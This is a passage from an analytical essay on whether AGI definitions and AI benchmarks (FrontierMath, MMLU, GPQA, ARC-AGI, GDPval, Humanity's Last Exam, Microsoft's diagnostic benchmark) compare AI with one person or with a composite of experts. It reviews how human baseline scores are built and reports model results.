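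This matters most for the highest of the three example profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. As the previous section found, only about 1 person in 106,000 would be in the top 1% on all ten if the faculties correlate at 0.5, so a sample of 1,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone with this profile. The drawing that illustrates the profile goes further and shows a system that beats the best score in the sample on every faculty, which amounts to a comparison with the strongest possible composite of the people in the sample.

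The standard is also stricter because the AI must reach the level on every faculty, not just on average. In the same model, about 1 person in 1,200 has an average across the ten faculties as high as that of a system at the 99th percentile on each. That is roughly ninety times as many people as reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Someone with a brilliant memory and merely good social skills can have the high average but falls short on social skills.

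The sample consists of ordinary educated adults, so this is still not the expert composite. A thousand of them would include few lawyers and probably no leading mathematician, so the 99th percentile in problem solving could be well below what a top specialist can do in their own field. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do, and they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a profile. They don't call any of the three profiles AGI. The lowest is a system below the median on at least one faculty, which they expect to struggle in some real situations, and the middle one is above the median on all ten.

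The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because tests for half of the faculties are largely missing. In March 2026, Google published the framework and announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, according to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently, which could change a system's score more than the choice of abilities does. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine attached to a model as a workaround that hides an unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, but their protocol requires that people and AI have the same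 access to external tools during the test.

### A different group of people for each task

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with different groups of people depending on the task. It defines five levels of performance. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" AGI the 90th and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare an AI's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

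Restricting the group in this way avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's typical human, since people with no medical training no longer lower the bar for surgery. But it makes the standard a composite at every level above the lowest. Suppose a person needs a score of at least 60 to count as skilled. In law, the skilled people are Ana and Chen, whose median is 77.5. In mathematics they are Ben and Chen, with a median of 75, and in chemistry only Chen qualifies, with 65. The AI scores 75 in each subject, which reaches the median in mathematics and chemistry, so it is "Competent" on most tasks. Ana reaches the median only in law, Ben only in mathematics and Chen only in chemistry, so none of them would count as Competent.

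Real people would do better than this if the list of tasks contained many everyday ones, such as writing a short essay. Morris and colleagues don't specify the list or the share of tasks that a system has to pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people don't perform consistently across all possible tasks either, yet they are generally intelligent. This is a fair reason to tolerate some failures. But if a person can be generally intelligent with uneven skills, it isn't obvious why an AI should need the median professional's skill in nearly every field.

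The same paper reviews nine earlier definitions, including one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He describes AGI as intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, and proposes five tasks to test it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Most adults can do the first two, but very few can do all five. Together the tasks require the skills of a cook, a programmer and a logician, which a reader couldn't tell from the description alone.

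Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, defines AGI as AI that isn't limited to particular jobs and can learn to do "as broad a range of tasks as a human". This standard is closer to a single person, but not much lower. A bright eighteen-year-old can become a lawyer, a chemist or a mathematician, but probably not a leading one in all three. A definition based on learning includes all three possibilities, which one based on current skills would leave out.

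Morris and colleagues also place some of these definitions at widely separated levels on their own scale. They match Shanahan's definition to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional, two levels higher. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig hold that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, because they regard generality as the key property and those models could discuss a very wide range of subjects. Morris and colleagues place this view at the lowest level, Emerging, and object that a model which can attempt mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet good enough at it. The two sides disagree about how well the AI has to perform, but could agree on how broad it already was.

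### Openly asking for more than any person can do

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who writes about AI risk, compares "full" AGI with a composite of experts. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he distrusts the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and because an AI would be far above them in some respects and below them in others. He defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, and can also learn new skills and apply its abilities in new domains. "No human has this type of intelligence", he writes, but large collections of top experts would have it if someone could combine them.

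Aguirre also names lower levels. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks at the level of an average human and sometimes above it, which he lists as a weak sense of "AGI". "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy, and counts as partial AGI. With these terms, a writer can call a system AGI in the weak sense but not the full one, without having to argue about the word.

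His two illustrations are less exact than his definition and much less demanding, because only the definition requires a composite of top experts. He first tells readers that full AGI could do their job at least as well as they do, provided they work mainly by computer or phone. Since this applies to every such reader, it describes a composite of workers, most of whom are not top experts. He then asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know or know of, combined into one. Ten people would leave most specialised fields without a top expert.

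Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. A laureate in chemistry is not usually an outstanding programmer and novelist as well, so this definition uses a composite of experts rather than one person, though it allows the AI to fall short in some fields.

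DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues similarly describe a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". Whether this is a single-person standard depends on what counts as an ability. Nearly every healthy adult has the full range if abilities are things like memory and planning. But if discovering a new theory in physics counts as an ability, hardly anyone has the full range, and an AI that did would also have to compose like the best composers. Hassabis's wording alone doesn't specify how good the AI has to be at each thing.

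Legg's definitions separate the one-person standard from the composite one. The definition he and Ben Goertzel popularised describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues respond by asking "what tasks?" and "which people?" Legg has since distinguished "minimal" from "full" AGI. Minimal AGI keeps the earlier standard, so a system that fails at something most people find easy doesn't qualify. Full AGI must match everything human minds can achieve, including the feats of exceptional people. The minimal version is close to a single typical person, because one person can do most of the tasks that people can typically do. The full version is a composite of experts, and it adds most of what specialists spend their careers learning.

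In the table below, an asterisk marks definitions whose wording or scoring suggests one person although several people set the bar.

| Definition | Whose performance? | Set per person or per task? | Where must the AI pass? | Comparator in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960s* | Anyone who does the work | Per task | Everywhere | Composite, level not given |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine* | The cleverest people | Per activity | Everywhere | Far above the expert composite |
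| Minsky, as quoted by Darrach | An average person | Per person | Everyday tasks | Single person |
| Gubrud | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Per task | Nearly all industrial and military work | Broadly competent composite |
| Müller and Bostrom* | Probably a typical professional | Per profession | Most professions | Broadly competent composite |
| AI Impacts surveys | Human workers | Per task | Everywhere, and more cheaply | Composite, level unclear |
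| OpenAI's charter | People paid for the work | Per task | Most valuable work | Composite, level unclear |
| METR | Experts | Per task | Vast majority of non-physical work | Close to the expert composite |
| Hendrycks and colleagues* | A well-educated adult | Per ability | Everywhere | Mild form of the broadly competent composite |
| Burnell and colleagues, 99th percentile profile* | Adults with secondary education | Per faculty | All ten faculties | Composite of high scorers, not of specialists |
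| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Per task | Most cognitive tasks | Broadly competent composite |
| Aguirre, full AGI, in Keep the Future Human | Top experts | Per task | Essentially everywhere | Expert composite |
| Amodei, powerful AI* | A Nobel Prize winner | Per field | Most relevant fields | Expert composite |
| Hassabis | Humans in general | Unclear | Everywhere | Depends on what counts as an ability |
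| Legg, minimal AGI | Typical people | Nearly per person | Tasks people can typically do | Close to a single person |
| Legg, full AGI | Exceptional people | Per task | Everywhere | Expert composite |

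## How do AI benchmarks build the human score?

A definition of AGI can leave open whose performance counts, but anyone who publishes a human score for a benchmark has to choose which people to test and how to combine their results.

The simplest method is to average all of Ana's, Ben's and Chen's marks, which gives 60.6. This number describes a typical participant, not a composite. Examiners get the same number whether they start by averaging each person's three marks or the marks in each subject. They can also give each participant a random share of the questions without changing the result much.

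Examiners can get the composite's 83.3 in two ways. If they know beforehand that Ana is a lawyer, Ben a mathematician and Chen a chemist, they can test each person only in their own subject. Or they can have everyone take every test and keep the best mark in each subject, which gives luck more influence. The most generous method counts a question as solved if at least one person solved it, and probably gives a higher score. The AI system's 75 is above the average participant's score but below all three composites.

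A few benchmarks base the human score on a majority vote. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes this method for parts of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests from 2019. Five crowdworkers answered a sample of 100 questions from a task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. If five workers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The majority answer can therefore be more accurate than any one worker's answers, even if the workers are all equally good at everything. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

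Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures and gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen models beat the people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, but only six beat those who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part.

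### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI combined the results of one competition in two ways and got very different human scores. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, which range from upper-undergraduate level to some that challenge even Fields Medal winners. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI invited about forty people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and others were experts with a graduate degree or a doctorate in progress. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The winning team got $1,000.

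The AI contestant was o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that was then the best on FrontierMath. The table converts the percentages back into problems.

| Way of counting | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| A team at the top of the usual range | 6 | 26% |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% |

The model solved less than one problem more than the average team and one fewer than a team at the top of the range. With 23 problems, a score of 22% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the results can't reliably distinguish the model from either. The model solved no problem that all the teams had failed to solve.

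None of these human scores comes from one person. The 19% uses the team standard, since the members of each team worked together. The 35% is a composite of teams, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it, and the teams never shared their work.

Epoch AI thinks 19% is probably too low, because no team had an expert in every field it needed. Sixteen of the problems were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The organisers made sure each team had at least one expert in some field, but most teams were roughly half undergraduates, which left two or three experts for four fields. The organisers also recruited mostly from mathematicians living around Boston. They tried to make knowledge matter less by choosing problems that needed less background or suited the participants, and by including seven general problems that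 a bright undergraduate could attempt. They also rewarded breadth by giving teams an extra point for each of the five categories in which they solved a problem.

In the combined score, a topologist on one team can make up for the lack of one on another. But where several teams had the right expert, it also gives humans what Epoch AI calls "multiple shots on goal", because only one team needed to succeed, while the model had one attempt. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on these 23 problems between the two figures, at around 20–30%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, sensibly requires evaluators to justify their choice if they summarise human results with something other than the mean, or the measure they used for the model.

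Epoch AI also estimated how people would score on the whole FrontierMath benchmark, which is easier than the competition was. Problems from the hardest of three tiers made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark's mix raises the average team's score to about 30% and the score for all teams combined to 52%. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that the most informative human baseline is between 30% and 50%.

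It expresses some doubt about the adjustment, because the same reweighting gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, nearly double the 19% it scored on the full benchmark. One possible reason is that the easier problems in the competition were easy even for their tiers. The adjusted score is also especially sensitive to the middle tier, which supplied just three competition problems but makes up 40% of the benchmark. Each of those three is worth about 13 points, against 2.5 points for a problem in the hardest tier. If the adjustment inflated the human scores in the same proportion as the model's, the human range would be roughly 15–27% instead.

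The time limit, by contrast, probably held the people back more than the model. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours in total, or about an hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem on the benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

AI systems have since gone well past these scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. In the first three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall it solved about half, which is near the top of the human range.

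Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of exceptionally difficult problems, and in June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the 23 competition problems may have been among them, which is another reason to treat the human scores with caution. On the fourth tier of the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. This tier has 41 private problems, so 97.6% would be 40 of them. The competition included no problems from this tier, so it provides no human score for comparison.

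Researchers can pool the successes of AI models just as Epoch AI pooled those of the human teams. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in the fourth tier, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* noted that all models together had solved 17. Pooling the teams in the competition also added two problems, raising the total from the six that a top team solved to eight. A fair comparison would set pooled humans against pooled models, or one team against one model.

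Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark avoids the problem of choosing a human. FrontierMath Erdős, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, consists of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were still unsolved in August 2026, so the human score started at zero, both for any one mathematician and for all mathematicians combined.

### Experts on the older benchmarks

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The "expert" figure of about 89.8%, the best-known composite in AI testing, is an estimate, not the score of any group that took the test. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and colleagues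 looked up how test-takers at the 95th percentile did on those exams, such as around 87% on the United States medical licensing exams. Where they couldn't find a figure, they made an educated guess.

The 89.8% score thus represents an imaginary person who is in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law and many other subjects at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 43.9%, which was higher than the untrained crowdworkers' score but less than half the composite's. In 2020, this result could accurately be described as either "above human level" or "far below human level", depending on which human score was used for comparison.

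GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, separates expertise from general ability more clearly. In the results that *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises, people with, or working towards, a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with free use of the web.

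These two figures give a rough estimate of one scientist's score on the whole test. If the three fields had the same number of questions, a chemist would get 65% on a third of the test and 34% on the rest, or about 44% overall. The baseline that uses a specialist for each subject is 21 points higher, even though each specialist performs only at their group's average.

Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most outsiders got it wrong. The checkers therefore score 100% on Diamond, while the 65% applies to the larger set. Neither figure is a good baseline for the 96.0% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

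BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors on subjects from physics to social bias, has two human scores, one for the average rater and one for the best. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a team of human experts attempted the tasks to provide a baseline. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues later chose 23 tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average rater, and named this subset BIG-Bench Hard. On it, the average rater scored 67.7%, while taking the best rater on each task gave 94.4%. The gap is almost 27 points, wide enough that a model can take years to cross it. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat the human score on 17 of the 23 tasks.

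| Benchmark | Lower human score | Higher human score | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (non-specialists) | 89.8% (estimate for top candidates) | 43.9% (GPT-3) | Over 90% (leading models by 2025) |
| GPQA | 34% (skilled outsiders) | 65% (experts in the field) | 39% (GPT-4, on Diamond) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, on Diamond) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.7% (average rater) | 94.4% (best rater per task) | Below the average rater on all 23 tasks | 93.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) |

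On MMLU and GPQA, models have now passed both human scores. The Claude model in the last row is from mid-2024 and is long out of date, but it shows that a model can score far above the average rater and still slightly below the composite.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the successor to these tests, has much harder questions and no comparable human score. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe how they collected its 2,500 public questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, with $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. One question is about a small bone in the tails of hummingbirds, and another requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script.

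A question went forward only if several leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these and selected among them, each in their own field. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this filter partly explains why models scored so low at first (GPT-4o got 2.7%). Nobody removed questions based on whether a human expert could answer them.

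*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, reports that human experts average above 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* says experts score around 90% in their own domains. However, the main text of the article on the exam by Phan and colleagues reports no such test of experts. The earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), discusses how often experts disagree about the answers, but experts may agree with an answer they could not have found themselves. Even if the 90% figure is right, it describes experts working in their own domains, so it is a composite of specialists' scores and not the score of one person.

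No one seems to have published a score for one person taking the whole exam, but the mix of subjects limits how high it could be. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. No real mathematician could answer all of them, and even one who did would have to guess at most of the other questions. About a quarter of the exam is multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing would add perhaps 3 points, for a total of around 44%. OpenAI reports that, with tools such as web search, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. Both scores are almost certainly higher than any individual human could get, at least without similar tools.

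At the other extreme, the contributors as a group would get nearly everything right, since each supplied answers with their questions. This is the most generous version of the "at least one person solved it" method, with one expert for each question. Tung Nguyen, a contributor quoted by Texas A&M (2026), makes a similar point about the variety of disciplines involved and finds it ironic that humans working together exposed the gaps in AI. The exam compares AI with many people, but they worked separately on most of the questions, so it doesn't test how well a team would do.

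### Does "humans solve 100%" describe anyone?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that require almost no knowledge, so specialisation should matter much less. François Chollet designed the original, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A human score of 100% on these puzzles sounds like the score an ordinary person would get.

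The human score is a group score. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues (2025) tested more than 400 members of the public and kept a puzzle for the scored sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. This rule guarantees the panel a score of 100%, because it excludes any puzzle the panel failed. The average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they attempted.

The two figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose nine people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it. At least two of them will succeed 99.6% of the time, so the group can solve nearly every puzzle even though each member fails two in five. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which makes the group's task harder than in this example, but the group still outscores its typical member.

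Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in the original ARC-AGI, without any such filter. They gave its 800 public puzzles to 1,729 people online, with three attempts per puzzle. On average, people solved 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half. Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles, or almost 99%, at least one person found the solution.

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 combines the results of people with no special training, not experts. Each puzzle had to be solved twice, so a single lucky guess wasn't enough. The score is good evidence that each puzzle is within the reach of ordinary people, but not that any ordinary person can solve them all, so a model can match an ordinary person without scoring 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 95.0%, reported by OpenAI, is far above the average participant's score.

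ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of the games, and leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra later got 99.9% with OpenAI's own test setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

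The test also measures how many actions a player needs. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by OpenAI, said GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and had "effectively" reached human parity. That baseline would be roughly a single-person standard if it used a typical player's count on every level, but a composite if it used the lowest count on each level.

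### One professional for each job

Two benchmarks of paid work use a method closer to how employers judge people. They compare the AI's work on each task with the work of one professional who does that kind of job, and a human judge decides which is better.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, with 30 tasks per occupation, such as drafting a legal brief or writing a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and produced a finished example of each. Other experts from the same occupation then compared that example with the AI's version without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. The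 professional tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

A win rate compares the AI directly with professionals, so there is no separate human score to beat. Two equally good professionals would beat each other equally often, and because ties count in the AI's favour, an equally good AI would score somewhat above 50%. An AI at that level matches a typical experienced professional in each occupation, not the best one. Across all 44 occupations, the human standard is therefore a composite that is more than competent in every field, since the professionals have 14 years of experience. A lawyer who matched the experts on every legal task and failed everywhere else would pass one task in 44, or about 2%.

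The Remote Labor Index uses nearly the same comparator as GDPval but gave a very different result. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, including product animations, architectural plans and video games. The projects had taken 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

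In the autumn of 2025, AI was close to the level of professionals on one benchmark and far below it on the other, although both compared it with one practitioner per task. The difference came mostly from the work. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, often need several kinds of files, and leave more for the worker to figure out. The 2.5% result is more than a year old and shouldn't be used to judge the agents of late 2026, but it still shows that benchmarks with the same kind of human comparison can differ greatly in difficulty.

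### Questions that people find easy

Most of these benchmarks test the hardest things people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead collects tasks that most people can complete. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

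Reviewers accepted a starting question only if it was simple, needed no special expertise, and would make a leading AI look absurd if it answered wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail the question at least once in four tries. The final 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The implied human is an ordinary person, and one person could answer all the questions well because none takes years of preparation. This test comes closest to a single-person standard of those described here, although it sets a low bar for what that person can do.

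The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try. Given four tries, they solved 100% of the question families. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants of a question, the five averaged 86% and the best reached 92%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

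Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Requiring every try to succeed exposes weaknesses that counting only the best try can hide, as happens with the eight FrontierMath teams. The results also somewhat understate AI's ability because, as on Humanity's Last Exam, questions were included only if some model got them wrong.

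People make careless mistakes too, so a human score under the same scoring rule would probably be below 100%. To measure it, examiners would have to give the same person each question and its variants several times. Pooling answers from different people would hide one person's mistakes behind another's correct answers.

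## Should a diagnostic AI be compared with one doctor or with a hospital?

Hospitals divide their work between generalists, who know something about most illnesses, and specialists, who know a great deal about a few. A family doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms refers the patient to a specialist. So it matters which doctors an AI has beaten. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced that Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved difficult cases more than four times as often as experienced physicians, who were all generalists working alone.

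### A patient played by a language model

The test behind the announcement is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They built it from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from common ones, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to very rare ones.

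Most earlier medical tests gave the AI the whole case at once. In this one, a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the case and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs.

A language model called the gatekeeper supplies the answers. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when the test-taker makes a specific request, such as for a complete blood count rather than "blood work." Published cases don't include the result of every test a doctor might order. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that such results were unavailable, which hinted that the original doctors had taken a different route. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged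 eight as potentially problematic, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's verdict on only five. They thought four of those five verdicts were too strict. The benchmark also tracks spending, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test, so that ordering every possible scan has a cost.

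### The doctors' scores

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians attempted the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden from themselves while building the AI system. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online. They also could not consult colleagues or textbooks, a restriction that King and Nori defend as allowing a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

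The 21 physicians completed an average of 36 cases each, at about 12 minutes per case. They got 19.9% right on average, and the best got 41%. That top score is probably partly luck, because if all 21 had been equally good, the highest scorer would still have got about a third of the cases right.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
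| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several orchestrated panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores in the table cover all 304 cases. On the 56 that the physicians saw, o3 (an OpenAI model) with the orchestrator and no budget limit diagnosed 47 correctly (83.9%), while the average physician diagnosed about 11. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, since the journal published most of those 56 cases after the models' training data ended.

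### Five doctors, one model

The orchestrator, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions and procedures that makes one language model play five members of a panel. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel agrees whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

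In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

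Comparing a panel of five with one doctor is fairer than it might seem, because the five share a single model's knowledge and their roles are steps in making a diagnosis, not medical specialties. The panel cut the cost of tests by 40% but added only 3.3 percentage points to o3's accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more. o3 already had most of the medical breadth, and the same seems to be true of newer versions. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases*, writes that stronger underlying models account for much of the system's improvement.

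Comparing the 85.5% with one doctor's score is harder to defend, because Nori and colleagues got it by running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. The matching human score would combine several physicians' answers, and the study's 764 human diagnoses, almost 14 per case, are enough to try this. If every physician had an independent 20% chance of being right on each case, at least one of the 14 would be right about 95% of the time, which is higher than any of the AI scores. The real figure must be lower, because some cases will have been too hard for nearly everyone, but it could still be much higher than the 20% average. That figure is also an upper limit on what a group of doctors could achieve by combining their answers, because they would have to recognise which one was right.

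### Textbooks and more ordinary patients

Critics in 2025 focused on how little help the doctors had. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors were all generalists who could not refer a patient to a specialist. It also asked whether the system was good at "finding zebras, not recognising horses", where zebras are rare diseases and horses are common ones. Mikhail's 2025 *Fortune* article, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, also noted that the study included no everyday cases. Nori and colleagues concede both points. They add that none of the patients was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

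A new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addresses part of this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system solved 83% of the journal's cases. Physicians solved 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and online references, so the references closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. They also reduced the advantage Microsoft claims for the system. Its researchers now describe the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, in the words of Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), whereas the 2025 announcement said more than four times.

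The new study also includes more typical emergency department cases. The system got 80% of these right and the physicians 47%, so its lead was 33 percentage points instead of 47 percentage points. These results are probably a better guide to how the system compares with a doctor on an ordinary shift, but the cases were still simulated and the physicians still worked individually.

In a separate study, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how they graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage (the first quick assessment) to admission. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), 67% of the model's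 diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, against 55% of the physicians'. This 12-point lead is much smaller than those in Microsoft's simulations, but the models, patients and grading all differ, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from using real patients.

### Which specialist is the right one?

In a passage on "superhuman performance", Nori and colleagues ask whether evaluators should compare diagnostic AI systems with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". They don't choose, but they acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master all of these cases, and that generalists might refer the more complex ones.

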